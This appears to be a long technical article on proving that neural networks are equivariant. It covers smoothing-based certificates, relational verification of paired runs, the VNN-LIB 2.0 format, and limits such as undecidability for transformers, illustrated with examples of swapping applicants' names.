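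The result depends on the model being equivariant, which must be established separately, for example from the way the model is built. If the model is only nearly equivariant, so that g⁻¹ f(gx′) and f(x′) can differ by up to η, the triangle inequality still guarantees a looser tolerance of δ + η. This could be useful for forces, where a small error may not matter. When the output is a choice between two names, any error is a wrong name, so η would have to be zero. In both cases, someone has to prove that the bound η holds for every x′ and g, which is the original problem of certifying equivariance.

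For invariant classifiers, this matches Schuchardt and Günnemann's earlier result that a certificate extends to every transformed version of the inputs it covers. They call the extended certificate orbit-based because it covers the orbit of every point in the original region. The extension works with any method of certifying that region.

Suppose a point cloud has two points on a line, and they move by 3.0 and 3.2. The Euclidean length of the change is about 4.4, far outside a certified radius of 0.15. But a shift-invariant classifier ignores the average movement of 3.1. The remaining movements are −0.1 and 0.1, with a Euclidean length of about 0.14, so the certificate covers the new cloud.

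Schuchardt and Günnemann also asked whether knowing that a classifier is invariant could justify an even larger certified region under randomized smoothing. For shifts it can't, because a shift-invariant classifier can still have the flat decision boundary that sets the limit for ordinary smoothing. But a rotation tilts a flat boundary, so no rotation-invariant classifier can have one. This makes the worst case less bad, so a stronger certificate is possible. In their experiments, the orbit-based certificate was still a good approximation when the noise was small.

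### Smoothing without losing equivariance

In 2023, many equivariant models had no method for certifying even ordinary robustness, and Schuchardt and colleagues knew of none for networks with continuous symmetries such as rotation. Randomized smoothing can certify these networks, but the noise it adds can destroy the equivariance that the cancellation depends on.

For example, a chooser that picks the applicant whose experience is closer to five years is equivariant. It stops being equivariant if it is smoothed by adding noise with a standard deviation of five years to Ben's number and none to Ana's. At (6, 5) the original chooser picks Ben, but the noise usually moves his number more than a year away from five, so Ana wins about 84 percent of the votes. At (5, 6) Ana matches the target exactly and wins practically all of them. The smoothed chooser therefore picks Ana both times. Adding the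 same kind of noise to both numbers solves the problem.

The method of combining the noisy outputs also matters. Suppose a network predicts a force in two dimensions, and three noisy copies give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Taking the median of each coordinate gives (0, 0). If we rotate all three outputs by 45 degrees, take the medians and rotate the result back, we get (0.5, 0.5).

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that smoothing preserves equivariance under three conditions:

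1. The original model is equivariant.
2. Transforming the input transforms the whole cloud of noisy copies in the same way.
3. Transforming all the outputs and then combining them gives the same result as combining them and then transforming.

The smoothed model is then a chain of equivariant steps, so it is equivariant too. They check the conditions for a range of common choices, including these:

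| Step | Choice | Transformations it respects |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | Gaussian, the same in every direction | Rotations, reflections, shifts, reorderings |
| Adding noise | Laplace or uniform, separate for each number | Shifts, reorderings |
| Adding noise | Random insertion and deletion of edges at fixed rates | Renumbering the nodes of a graph |
| Combining outputs | Majority vote for each output | Reorderings |
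| Combining outputs | Average | Reorderings, rotations, shifts, rescaling |
| Combining outputs | Median of each number | Reorderings, shifting or rescaling each number |
| Combining outputs | Center of the smallest ball that holds half the outputs | Anything that preserves distances between outputs |

Averaging can certify force predictions only if every output has a known upper and lower limit. Center smoothing, the last method, doesn't need these limits, and it directly bounds how far the output can move.

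A choice between two names meets all three conditions if the chooser is equivariant, both files get the same kind of noise, and an exact tie in the vote counts as "no preference". Swapping the files also swaps them in the distribution of noisy copies, so Ana's and Ben's shares of the vote trade places. Two runs with fresh random noise may still disagree if the vote is close, because the theorem concerns the exact probabilities.

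### Point clouds and molecules

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the approach on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D computer models of objects in 40 classes. They represented each object by 1,024 points on its surface, scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1. The order of the points shouldn't affect the label, so this is a test of invariance. They used two classifiers that ignore the order by design, PointNet and DGCNN, with Gaussian noise and a majority vote over 10,000 samples. Each certificate had a confidence of 99.9 percent.

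With noise of 0.05, the smoothed PointNet classified 88 percent of the test objects correctly and DGCNN 90.4 percent. With noise of 0.25, accuracy fell to 75.5 and 79.9 percent, but the certificates reached a distance of up to 0.8, about the most that 10,000 samples can certify at that noise level. If all the points move equally far, a total distance of 0.8 allows each to move by 0.025, or 2.5 percent of the sphere's radius. The points may also be reordered in any way.

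Certifying all 2,468 test objects took 82 minutes for PointNet (about two seconds each) and ten hours for DGCNN, and none of that time was spent checking orderings of the points.

3DVerifier, a specialized verifier for PointNet, certified an average radius of 0.959. Because PointNet is invariant to reordering, these certificates also hold for distance measured after reordering, although the developers didn't design the verifier for that distance. Unlike smoothing, 3DVerifier can't handle DGCNN.

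In a second experiment, Schuchardt and colleagues tested equivariance in the full sense by predicting the force on every atom in a molecule. When the molecule rotates, the forces must rotate with it. They used MD17, which contains many arrangements of the atoms in each of eight molecules. Their main model, DimeNet++, respects rotations, shifts and reorderings, and they combined Gaussian noise with center smoothing to preserve this property. They trained a model on 1,000 arrangements of each molecule and certified its predictions on another 1,000, with 99 percent confidence.

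The model's average error was between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å (a unit of force), depending on the molecule. For changes of up to 2 femtometers in the atoms' positions, the average certified limit on the change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than this error. The guarantee holds for every rotation of the molecule, even though a large rotation moves the atoms far more than 2 femtometers.

The certified changes in shape are tiny, however. A femtometer is a millionth of a nanometer, and chemical bonds are typically over 100,000 femtometers long. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that the certificates could cover measurement errors or errors from earlier steps of a simulation, but those errors would have to be just as small. They also tested noise levels 10 and 100 times higher, and the certified limits on the forces grew roughly in proportion. At 100 times the noise, the limits would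 be about 8 to 50 times the model's average error. Part of that growth is unavoidable, because the true forces change when the atoms move.

Better predictions didn't always come with better certificates. SphereNet had a lower error than SchNet, but its certified limits on how much the forces could change were more than ten times as large. Both models respect the same symmetries, so equivariance alone doesn't determine how stable a model is under small changes.

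Schuchardt and colleagues also certified networks that label the nodes of a graph. If someone renumbers the nodes, the list of labels must change order to match. Their certificates cover every renumbering combined with a limited number of edits to the graph. Trying all the renumberings would be infeasible, since one of the graphs had 2,708 nodes.

### Where this approach stops

These certificates depend on someone correctly identifying which transformations should change the answer. The answer to "Whose name comes first in the alphabet?" is still Ana after a swap, so a certificate that the answer switches would guarantee a mistake.

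Schuchardt and colleagues also mostly assume that transforming two inputs in the same way doesn't change the distance between them. Renaming satisfies this assumption if distance is the number of positions at which two texts have different words, because a one-to-one replacement doesn't change which positions differ. The assumption generally fails if distance is measured between the words' embeddings, since the embeddings of "Ana" and "Ben" may be closer together than those of the names that replace them. They offer an alternative definition for such cases, but it requires the predictions on all transformed versions of x to be robust, not just the prediction at x.

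Rotating a square image by 90 degrees only reorders its pixels, so rotating it back restores the original exactly. Rotating it by 30 degrees requires averaging neighboring pixels, which rotating it back doesn't fully undo. A network that is equivariant in theory may therefore be only approximately equivariant on actual images.

The main restriction is that the model must already be equivariant. Models for molecules, graphs and point clouds usually are, but Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge that models without built-in equivariance, such as vision transformers, perform better on some tasks. They leave certifying such models, and almost equivariant ones, to future work. The language models in Rozado's hiring experiment are not equivariant either, since they often kept choosing the same name after a swap. For such models, the condition still contains g, and an ordinary stability certificate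 at x proves nothing about the answer at gx.

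## Checking equivariance by comparing two runs

When a model's design doesn't guarantee equivariance, checking for it requires comparing the model's outputs before and after the transformation. This takes two runs for a pair of files and six for three names, one for each ordering. If the model has no randomness, the comparison can prove equivariance because the runs cover every transformation in the group, but the proof applies only to that input.

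Checking a small region around a known input is only slightly harder. Suppose each number in the network for Ana and Ben, without the constant 7, can vary by up to a year. The network picks Ana at (7, 3), so equivariance requires it to pick Ben at (3, 7). A verifier can check that the network picks Ana everywhere in the square around (7, 3) and Ben everywhere in the square around (3, 7). These are two ordinary stability questions because the right answers are known in advance.

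The problem changes when the region is large enough for the right answer to vary. Suppose each applicant has between 0 and 40 years of experience. The correct answer to the swapped files is now Ben for some inputs and Ana for others, depending on the network's answer to the original files. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, trace this difficulty to the lack of a fixed reference point. If the network picks Ana somewhere in the region, we can tell whether it is at fault only by comparing its answers to the original and swapped files.

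### Properties of pairs of runs

A property that relates several runs of the same program is a hyperproperty. Cheng and Farzan (2025), in *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification*, define a k-safety property as one where k finite runs are enough to show that a program violates it. For example, a program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. Two runs with the same input and different outputs prove that it isn't, so determinism is a 2-safety property.

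Equivariance is also a 2-safety property, since a violation is a pair of runs, on x and gx, whose answers don't match. Showing a violation of stability around a fixed input takes only one run, because the answer at that input is already known.

Proving equivariance over a whole region can take fewer comparisons than proving it at a single input. Suppose a network handles the transformations g and h correctly at every input in a region, and the region contains all transformed versions of its members. Then

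f(ghx) = g f(hx) = gh f(x)

so the network also handles their combination correctly. For a point cloud, combinations of just two rearrangements produce every possible ordering. One exchanges the first two points, and the other moves every point one place along and the last point to the front. Two proofs over the region would therefore cover every ordering. The shortcut fails at a single input, because hx is a different input and nobody has checked g there.

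Some papers use the word "verification" for a test on examples. *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs* (2026), in a section on equivariance verification, applies nine rotations to three-dimensional grids and measures the average change in the network's output over a test set. The output should stay fixed, so this is a test of invariance. If the nine rotations left the output exactly unchanged at every possible input, so would the other 15 of a cube's 24 rotations, but the test covers only some inputs.

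### Joining two copies

Verifiers normally reason about one run, but there is a standard way to turn two runs into one, called self-composition. It joins two copies of the program into a larger program. For equivariance, the joined network works as follows:

1. It takes one input x and computes gx.
2. It runs one copy of f on x and another copy on gx.
3. It applies g to the output of the first copy and subtracts the result from the output of the second.

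The final output is f(gx) − g f(x), which must be zero throughout the region. For a swap, the added steps only reorder numbers and subtract them, so ordinary network layers can perform them exactly.

Boetius and Leue give a general version of this construction. One auxiliary network generates the inputs to compare, and another returns a number that is non-negative exactly when the outputs satisfy the requirement. People construct both networks by hand instead of training them. The joined network satisfies an ordinary one-run property if and only if the original network satisfies the hyperproperty. Any verifier that accepts the joined network can therefore attempt the proof, and α,β-CROWN already handled networks of this general form in 2023.

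They use this to express five global specifications. None of them is equivariance, which the last row adds for comparison.

| Property | Inputs compared | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Two inputs, where one chosen number is at least as large in the second | A chosen output is no larger for the second |
| Global robustness | Any two inputs within a fixed distance | No output changes by more than a fixed amount |
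| Global robustness with an extra class | Any two inputs within a fixed distance | Same class, unless the network marks either input as "not robust" |
| Lipschitz continuity | Any two inputs | Outputs differ by at most K times as much as the inputs |
| Dependency fairness | Copies of one input with each possible value of a sensitive attribute | Same class for every copy |
| Equivariance | x and gx | f(gx) = g f(x) |

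Dependency fairness comes closest. It is a form of invariance, because it requires a decision to stay the same when, for example, only the applicant's recorded sex changes. Boetius and Leue consider it too simple a test of fairness, because a network that never receives the attribute will pass.

Specifications like these are easy to get wrong. The definition of monotonicity compares two inputs by one chosen number but allows their other numbers to differ. If the chosen number is the same in both inputs, either one can be treated as the smaller, so their outputs must be equal. The output can therefore depend only on the chosen number. Requiring the other numbers to be equal fixes this.

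One advantage of the equivariance check over global robustness is that it adds no free input values, because x determines gx. In global robustness both inputs can vary, so the joined network has twice as many free input values as the original.

Joining the two runs into one network doubles the number of units, but the result is an ordinary ReLU network, so verifying it remains in the same complexity class as other ReLU verification problems.

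### No room for loose bounds

A stability proof can use fairly loose bounds when the true margin is large. For Ana and Ben, the lower bound of 9 could have been much looser and still proved the decision stable. Loose bounds can't prove exact equivariance, because a verifier has to show that the difference between two outputs is exactly zero. Rounding can also make the results differ in the last digit if the two copies add the same numbers in a different order, even when the formulas are identical.

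For decisions, a small tolerance can still give a useful guarantee. Let m(x) be Ana's score minus Ben's, and let sx be the swapped input. If the scores trade places under the swap, m(sx) equals −m(x), and the sum

S(x) = m(x) + m(sx)

is zero. Suppose a verifier proves only that S stays between −η and η. Then the decision switches correctly whenever the winner leads by more than η, because the swap must reverse the sign of m.

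With the constant 7, Ana's margin is a − b + 7 before the swap and b − a + 7 after it, so S is always 14. The decision is guaranteed to switch if Ana leads by more than 14 points before the swap, which happens when she has over seven more years of experience than Ben. Without the constant, S is zero.

### What separate bounds lose

A small example shows how a verifier can lose the connection between the two copies. Suppose the margin of candidate 1 over candidate 2 is

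d(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

where each number lies between −1 and 1. Swapping the inputs gives ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁), which is −d(x₁, x₂), so the sum S is exactly 0 everywhere.

Bounding each copy separately shows that the margin lies between −1 and 1 in each. Adding these intervals gives a range of −2 to 2 for S. The resulting guarantee never applies, because it requires a lead of more than 2 and no lead exceeds 1.

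The interval from −1 to 1 is already exact for each copy, so tighter bounds on either one wouldn't help. The error comes entirely from treating the copies' inputs as unrelated. The first copy returns 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is zero or negative, and the second copy returns −1 at those inputs.

Cutting the square into smaller ones tightens the bounds, but it takes many squares. Where both numbers are positive, squares with side w give bounds of −2w and 2w on S. Proving that S is within 0.01 of zero there takes 40,000 squares with side 0.005, and no number of squares can prove that S is exactly zero.

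Linear relaxation works better if the verifier applies it to the joined network. With the upper line (z + 1)/2 for each subtracted ReLU and the lower line z/2 for each added one, the lower bound on S is

½x₁ − (x₂ + 1)/2 + ½x₂ − (x₁ + 1)/2 = −1

The terms with x₁ and x₂ cancel because both copies refer to the same inputs, and only the relaxation error remains. By symmetry, the upper bound is 1.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error. If x₁ and x₂ are both positive, S is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁), which is zero. It is also zero in the other three cases, so the proof takes four cases. Two copies with k undecided units each allow up to 2^(2k) combinations, compared with 2^k for one copy. Here that would be 16, but fixing the sign of x₁ decides one unit in each copy.

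The same problem arises in verifying ordinary programs. Cheng and Farzan consider a program that divides n by d by repeatedly subtracting d and counting the subtractions, and they want to prove that a larger n never gives a smaller result. A verifier that analyzes the two runs one after the other has to establish that the program computes exact integer division, which automated solvers can't do. If the runs proceed in lockstep, the verifier only has to show that the smaller number stays smaller after each subtraction and so runs out no later.

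The best way to match the runs depends on the property. A proof that doubling n at least doubles the result should match every two subtractions in the run on the larger number with one in the other run. Cheng and Farzan let the user specify the matching, and the kinds they offer made nearly all of their 103 test problems solvable. Swapped inputs also need a suitable matching, as in the methods for neural networks.

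### Tracking differences between copies

Most work on relational verification of neural networks concerns robustness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of global robustness in which a chosen output may differ by at most δ between any two inputs in a region that are at most ε apart.

RaVeN, a 2024 verifier, bounds the difference between each unit's values in the two copies of the network. Fukuda and colleagues, whose work builds on RaVeN, call these differences relational neurons. At a weighted sum, the biases cancel, so the verifier multiplies the incoming differences by the weights. At a ReLU, the output difference is never larger in magnitude than the input difference.

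Suppose a ReLU's input is between −1 and 1 in each copy, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. Bounding the outputs separately only limits their difference to between −1 and 1, while tracking the difference limits it to between −0.1 and 0.1.

Some looseness remains. Let Δ be the difference between the two inputs to the ReLU, with a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. RaVeN encloses the output difference between two straight lines:

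l(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ output difference ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l)

With limits of −0.1 and 0.1, these lines allow an output difference of up to 0.05 in either direction when Δ is zero, although the true difference is then zero because the two inputs are equal. RaVeN also uses the bounds on the individual units. For instance, if those bounds show that both inputs are negative, both outputs must be zero.

RABBit, also from 2024, added branch and bound to relational verification. It addresses universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that cause errors when added to many different inputs. It splits on individual units, as ordinary branch and bound does.

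Fukuda and colleagues' method, SABRE, instead splits on the sign of a difference, Δ. If Δ is positive, the output difference lies between 0 and Δ, and if Δ is negative, it lies between Δ and 0. This removes the error at Δ = 0. In their small example, splitting an individual unit narrowed the bounds on the output difference to −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting a relational neuron raised the lower bound to −0.067.

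But SABRE is incomplete. A Δ of 0.1 doesn't determine the output difference, which is 0.1 if both inputs are positive and 0 if both are negative. SABRE never splits on the inputs' signs, so it can run out of splits without deciding whether the property holds.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. They ran RaVeN first, then used branch and bound on the problems it left unsolved. For comparison, they adapted RABBit's splitting method to the same problems in two versions. The last column gives the better result for each set of networks. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

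| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE another 204, so together they solved 39 percent. SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. When Fukuda and colleagues replaced this estimate with a random choice, SABRE added only 116 solutions.

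The networks were small, with about 300 to 9,500 units. On ACAS Xu, RaVeN and SABRE solved 109 of 230 problems within seven minutes each, while the best tools in the 2026 competition settled every one-run ACAS Xu question in under two minutes. The questions differ and SABRE is a research prototype, so this comparison can't show how much time the second run adds, but it suggests that comparing runs remains difficult even for very small networks.

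"Global" here means only within a specified region of inputs. For ACAS Xu, the region comes from the system's operating limits. For the image networks, it is a box around one image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 12/256 of the full range. Both inputs may vary inside the box, so the question is still relational, but a proof does not cover most possible images.

### From small changes to swaps

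Fukuda and colleagues didn't test swaps or other symmetries, so we can only infer how well these methods would certify equivariance. As they stand, the methods seem unlikely to do well. They work because the inputs start close together, at most 0.1 apart for ACAS Xu and 3/256 for the images, but a swap can move a number across its whole range.

In the example with the margin d, RaVeN would pair the unit ReLU(x₁) in one copy with the same unit in the other, which receives x₂ after the swap. Their inputs can differ by up to 2, so tracking the difference gives a range from −2 to 2 for the difference between their outputs. The separate bounds already give a tighter range, from −1 to 1.

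Splitting on the sign of the difference wouldn't help either, because both differences are zero at x₁ = x₂ = 0, so this point belongs to both halves of every split. The relaxation still allows each subtracted ReLU to be one half there, and the lower bound on S stays at −1. Splitting on the signs of x₁ and x₂ instead solved the same problem in four cases. A method designed for small changes can therefore do worse on a swap than ordinary branch and bound.

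The example becomes easy if the verifier pairs units crosswise. ReLU(x₁) in the first copy receives the same number as the other unit in the second copy, so every difference is zero at the input and stays zero after the ReLU, and the proof needs no splitting. The network for Ana and Ben has the same structure, since h₁ in one copy always equals h₂ in the other.

This works because those networks pair every unit with a matching one, but a network can be equivariant without such pairs. For example, the margin ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 2 uses only one unit. For inputs between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input is never negative, so the margin equals x₁ − x₂ and changes sign when the inputs are swapped, as it should. The proof is easy here because the formula simplifies, but a large trained network may have neither exact pairs nor such a simple formula.

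We can also give two networks the same input instead of giving one network two inputs. The first network is f. The second exchanges the inputs, runs f, and exchanges the outputs back, so it computes g⁻¹ f(gx), and f is equivariant exactly when the two networks agree on every input. The exchanges only reorder the weights in the first and last layers. The difference between the two networks' inputs is now zero, however far apart x and gx are, but their weights differ.

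Fukuda and colleagues mention differential verification, a separate line of research that compares two networks on the same input. Its methods may therefore suit equivariance better than methods for global robustness do. They would probably work best if renumbering the units could make the two networks' weights nearly equal. For Ana and Ben, renumbering makes the weights identical. But training alone gives no reason to expect such a close match, and finding the best renumbering in a large network would be a separate search problem.

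The experiments contain one hint that larger differences favor SABRE. On CIFAR-10, with inputs at most 1/256 apart, SABRE added 5 solutions while each version of individual splitting added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and each version of individual splitting added 4. But 3/256 is just over 1 percent of the range, so this trend doesn't show what would happen when a value moves from one end of its range to the other.

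Changing fewer inputs might also help. In a test on 45 problems, SABRE solved 41 when an eighth of the input numbers could vary and 24 when all of them could. Swapping two names changes only the parts of a file that contain them, but those parts change a lot, and the rest of the file must still vary for the proof to cover other applicants.

### Direct checks

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* uses a joined network to check equivariance directly. The verifier divides the input region along the boundaries where units switch on or off, adding a boundary only when the check requires it.

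In each piece where both copies are linear, the verifier can compare their weights and constants. If these match, the outputs are equal throughout the piece, at least in exact arithmetic. In the earlier example, the four sign cases are such pieces, and every coefficient of S is zero in each. A large network can have exponentially many pieces, so the search may reach its compute limit before finding an answer.

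In the experiments, a graph network passed the check for renumbering its nodes. A convolutional image network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, passed 85 percent of the checks for shifted images. The failures occurred at the padded edges. Convolutional networks often add a border of zeros so that edge pixels have as many neighbors as the others.

A row of four pixels, all equal to 1, shows how padding breaks the symmetry. Suppose each output is the sum of a pixel and its two neighbors, with zeros beyond both ends. The outputs are 2, 3, 3, 2. Shifting the row one place to the right, with the last pixel moving to the front, leaves the input unchanged, so the outputs are again 2, 3, 3, 2. An equivariant layer would have shifted its outputs too, giving 2, 2, 3, 3.

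The 85 percent figure therefore does not certify that the network is mostly equivariant. One valid counterexample disproves exact equivariance over the whole region, and the remaining checks cover only what they examined. The failures are still useful because they show that the padding is the cause. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* calls its program a minimal prototype, and these results give little evidence of how the approach would perform on large networks.

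### A common format for relational questions

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification questions, couldn't refer to two runs of a network. A VNN-LIB file describes the conditions on the inputs and outputs, and a separate file contains the network. If a condition involved more than a single run's outputs, researchers had to build the comparison into the network file. For example, Ladner and colleagues report that one benchmark's developers added a connection from the inputs to the outputs because their condition involved both.

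In December 2025, Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. In this version, a query can refer to several networks, inputs and outputs, as well as a network's hidden layers. The accompanying paper, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), defines exactly what such queries mean and also allows them to apply the same network several times. A query about equivariance can now state directly that the second input is a rearrangement of the first and that the outputs must match after the same rearrangement. The verifier still has to prove this, but its developers no longer need a special network file for every symmetry.

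The 2026 competition was the first to use this version. All 24 sets in the regular track also had an older version of their questions. Four sets in the smaller extended track existed only in the new format, including two based on ACAS Xu:

- Monotonic ACAS Xu has 50 questions about 31 networks. Monotonicity compares two runs, but it requires an output to move in one direction as an input grows, so it shares the form of an equivariance question without testing a symmetry.
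- Isomorphic ACAS Xu has 50 questions about 50 networks. "Isomorphic" means having the same structure, which suggests a comparison between similarly built networks. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description from its proposers, so the name is weak evidence either way.

None of the sets that they do describe tests equivariance.

Existing tools could adapt to the new questions. PyRAT's developers credit its relational zonotopes, which track how quantities in different runs or networks vary together. α,β-CROWN scored 600 points in the extended track, the maximum for its six sets, so no tool beat it on any of them. CORA entered only the two ACAS Xu sets and earned 158 of 200 possible points. Scores are relative to the best tool's result, so they don't show how many of the 100 questions any tool solved.

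ACAS Xu could also provide a real equivariance test. A verifier could mirror each encounter, so that an aircraft approaching from the left approaches from the right, and check that the left-turn and right-turn advisories swap. Each encounter has only two versions, the original and its mirror image, and the networks have only five inputs, so this test would be much easier than one that renames people in a text.

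## Renamings from an unlimited supply of names

Mirroring an aircraft encounter produces one new version of it, but a text about five people has about 9.03 × 10^9 versions if their names can come from a list of 100. The first person can have any of the 100 names, the second any of the other 99, and so on, which gives 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 versions. A program that ran a model 100 times a second would need almost three years to compare them all, and the result would apply only to that text. Any fixed list also leaves names out, since parents keep inventing them.

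### Two proofs for 26! renamings

A large group doesn't always need a long proof. The shortcut for point clouds works here too: a network that handles the transformations g and h correctly at every input also handles their combination correctly. The same goes for their inverses, because

f(g⁻¹x) = g⁻¹g f(g⁻¹x) = g⁻¹ f(gg⁻¹x) = g⁻¹ f(x)

Repeating these steps covers everything built from g, h and their inverses. If that is the whole group, g and h generate it.

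An alphabetical list of 26 names, one for each letter, has 26! rearrangements, about 4 × 10^26. Like the orderings of a point cloud, they can all be built from two moves. One swaps the first two names, and the other is a cycle that replaces each name with the next and the last with the first. We can swap the fifth and sixth names by running the cycle backwards four times, swapping the first two, and running the cycle forwards four times. The same method swaps any two neighbors in the alphabet, and these swaps can put any list in any order. For the list of 100 names, two proofs would likewise cover all 9.03 × 10^9 versions of every text.

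However, those two proofs would have to cover all texts, while the nine billion comparisons concern only one. None of the verifiers described so far can prove anything about a large language model's behavior on all texts.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose a verifier proves only that f(gx) and g f(x) differ by at most δ for each generator g, and that applying the same renaming to two outputs doesn't change the distance between them. Then f(ghx) is within δ of g f(hx), which is within δ of gh f(x), so two generators combined may be off by as much as 2δ, and a chain of n generators by as much as nδ. Reversing the order of 26 names takes 325 swaps of neighbors, because there are 325 pairs of names and each swap reverses only one pair. If δ is 0.001, the verifier guarantees only that the error for a full reversal is at most 0.325.

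The error can get that large. For example, a network might score 26 applicants correctly except that it adds 0.001 to every score for each pair of files out of alphabetical order. Swapping two names that are neighbors in the alphabet changes the order of only one pair, so the error is 0.001. If the files start in alphabetical order, reversing all the names puts all 325 pairs out of order and raises every score by 0.325.

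Proving more renamings directly shortens the chains:

| Renamings proved at every input | Number of proofs | Longest chain for 26 names |
|---|---|---|
| One swap and the cycle | 2 | 975 or less |
| Every swap of neighbors | 25 | 325 |
| Every swap of two names | 325 | 25 |
| Every rearrangement | about 4 × 10^26 | 1 |

The 975 comes from sorting the names with at most 25 full turns of the cycle (650 steps) and at most 325 swaps. If the proofs are exact, δ is zero and the length of the chain doesn't matter.

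### Circles and lists

An image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but finitely many checks can cover them all. Suppose a classifier's margin is at least 0.5 at each whole number of degrees and changes by at most 0.8 per degree. Every angle is within half a degree of a whole number, so the margin is at least 0.1 at every angle, and 360 checks cover the full circle.

This works because the circle is compact, which means that any collection of open intervals covering it contains a finite number that still cover it. If the margin is positive at every angle and varies continuously, each angle lies in a small open interval where the margin stays positive. Finitely many of these intervals cover the circle, although the number may be very large if the margin changes quickly.

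Names don't have such intervals around them. "Anna" is spelled almost like "Ana", but a model may process the two differently, so checking one proves nothing about the other. If the list of names is infinite, any finite number of checks leaves infinitely many unchecked. Shifts along an endless line are continuous but have a similar problem, because finitely many one-meter intervals can't cover the line.

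### When a few names can stand for all

Finitely many names can still be enough to check a program that uses names only in limited ways. In 1986, Pierre Wolper showed this for programs that move data around without examining it, a property called data independence. An example is a buffer, which must pass on each message it receives exactly once and in the right order. Three different messages are enough to check the buffer, even though infinitely many are possible.

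Three kinds of message, white, red and blue, are enough to check the buffer. Each test stream is white except for one red message and one blue message somewhere after it. If the red and blue messages always come out exactly once and in that order, wherever they were in the stream, the buffer handles every stream correctly. Its behavior doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so it would treat any other two messages in those positions the same way.

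Later versions of the idea also let a program test whether two values are equal. Suppose a chooser reads the names of two applicants and can copy names, compare them with each other, and compare them with "Ana". It might favor Ana, so it might not be equivariant. Five names are enough to find out: "Ana" and four stand-ins. A violation consists of a file and a renamed version of it, which together contain at most four names other than "Ana". If we replace those four with the stand-ins, the chooser can't tell the difference, so the violation is still there. If no violation occurs with the five names, none occurs with any names. (The verifier must still cover the rest of the file, such as the applicants' experience.)

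If the program also can't compare anything with "Ana", it is automatically equivariant, because it does the same thing whatever the names are.

Ip and Dill built this restriction into a verifier's input language in the 1990s. Their scalarset is a data type whose values a program may compare for equality but not add or order. The verifier can enforce this rule by reading the program, and it then needs to check only one member of each orbit.

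The theory of nominal sets, which Gabbay and Pitts introduced in 1999, treats in general objects that each depend on finitely many names from an infinite supply. For example, there are infinitely many pairs of names, but they form only two orbits under renaming, one of pairs that repeat a name and one of pairs of different names. A list of five names has 52 possible patterns of repetition, so an algorithm can check 52 representatives instead of infinitely many lists.

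All three approaches require knowing what the program does with names. Without that knowledge, testing any finite list of names is not enough. A construction in *The Power of Hard Attention Transformers on Data Sequences* (Bergsträßer, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows this for transformers that read arbitrary numbers instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For any positive threshold, it gives a transformer that accepts a sequence exactly when its first number is above the threshold. Suppose each name has its own whole number, and someone tests the transformer on a million names. If the threshold is higher than all the numbers tested, the transformer rejects every sequence that starts with a tested name but accepts sequences that start with any of infinitely many other names.

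### Why language models don't fit

A language model does more with names than check whether they are equal. It multiplies each token's embedding by the model's weights, so "Ana" and "Ben" lead to different calculations from the first layer on. The models in Rozado's hiring experiment chose women's names more often than men's, so they must have used something about the names besides whether they were equal.

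Names often carry useful information. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2025) gives the example of two variables for an electricity bill and a water bill. Swapping their names throughout a program doesn't affect the calculation, but a reader needs the names to know what the numbers mean. A model that ignored names completely would lose this information.

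Işık and Li (2026) point out in *Names Don't Matter* that a fixed embedding table has no entry for a token outside the training vocabulary. Language models usually split an unfamiliar name into several tokens instead. But if "Ana" is one token and its replacement is four, each mention gets longer and shifts the words after it. The renaming then no longer swaps one embedding for another, so a verifier can't express it by reordering the embedding table.

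*Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) found early evidence of such problems in Codex, a programming model by OpenAI. The study replaced the variable names in problem descriptions and had Codex write 20 programs for each problem. Performance fell most with UUIDs, long random identifiers that split into many tokens. It also fell with simple letters such as A, B and C, so the number of tokens can't be the only cause. The programs often used the variable names from the original descriptions but rarely used the simple replacements. An equivariant model would have used the new names wherever it had used the old ones.

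The number of people in a text also varies. Four stand-ins were enough for two applicants, but 200 applicants would need 400, and a text of unlimited length can mention any number of people. So a fixed list of stand-ins could cover every text only if the input length were limited, even for a model that only compared names for equality.

### What no algorithm can decide

If texts can be any length, there may be no algorithm that can settle whether a model handles a renaming correctly. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) that it is undecidable whether a transformer answers "yes" to at least one text, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer. This holds even for transformers with two attention layers, ordinary softmax and no information about word order.

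Their proof uses the fact that transformers can test polynomial equations and inequalities on word counts. For example, a transformer can output "yes" exactly when the number of times "red" occurs, x, and the number of times "blue" occurs, y, satisfy x² = 2y² + 1. A text with three "red"s and two "blue"s produces a "yes". Some text produces a "yes" exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every polynomial equation.

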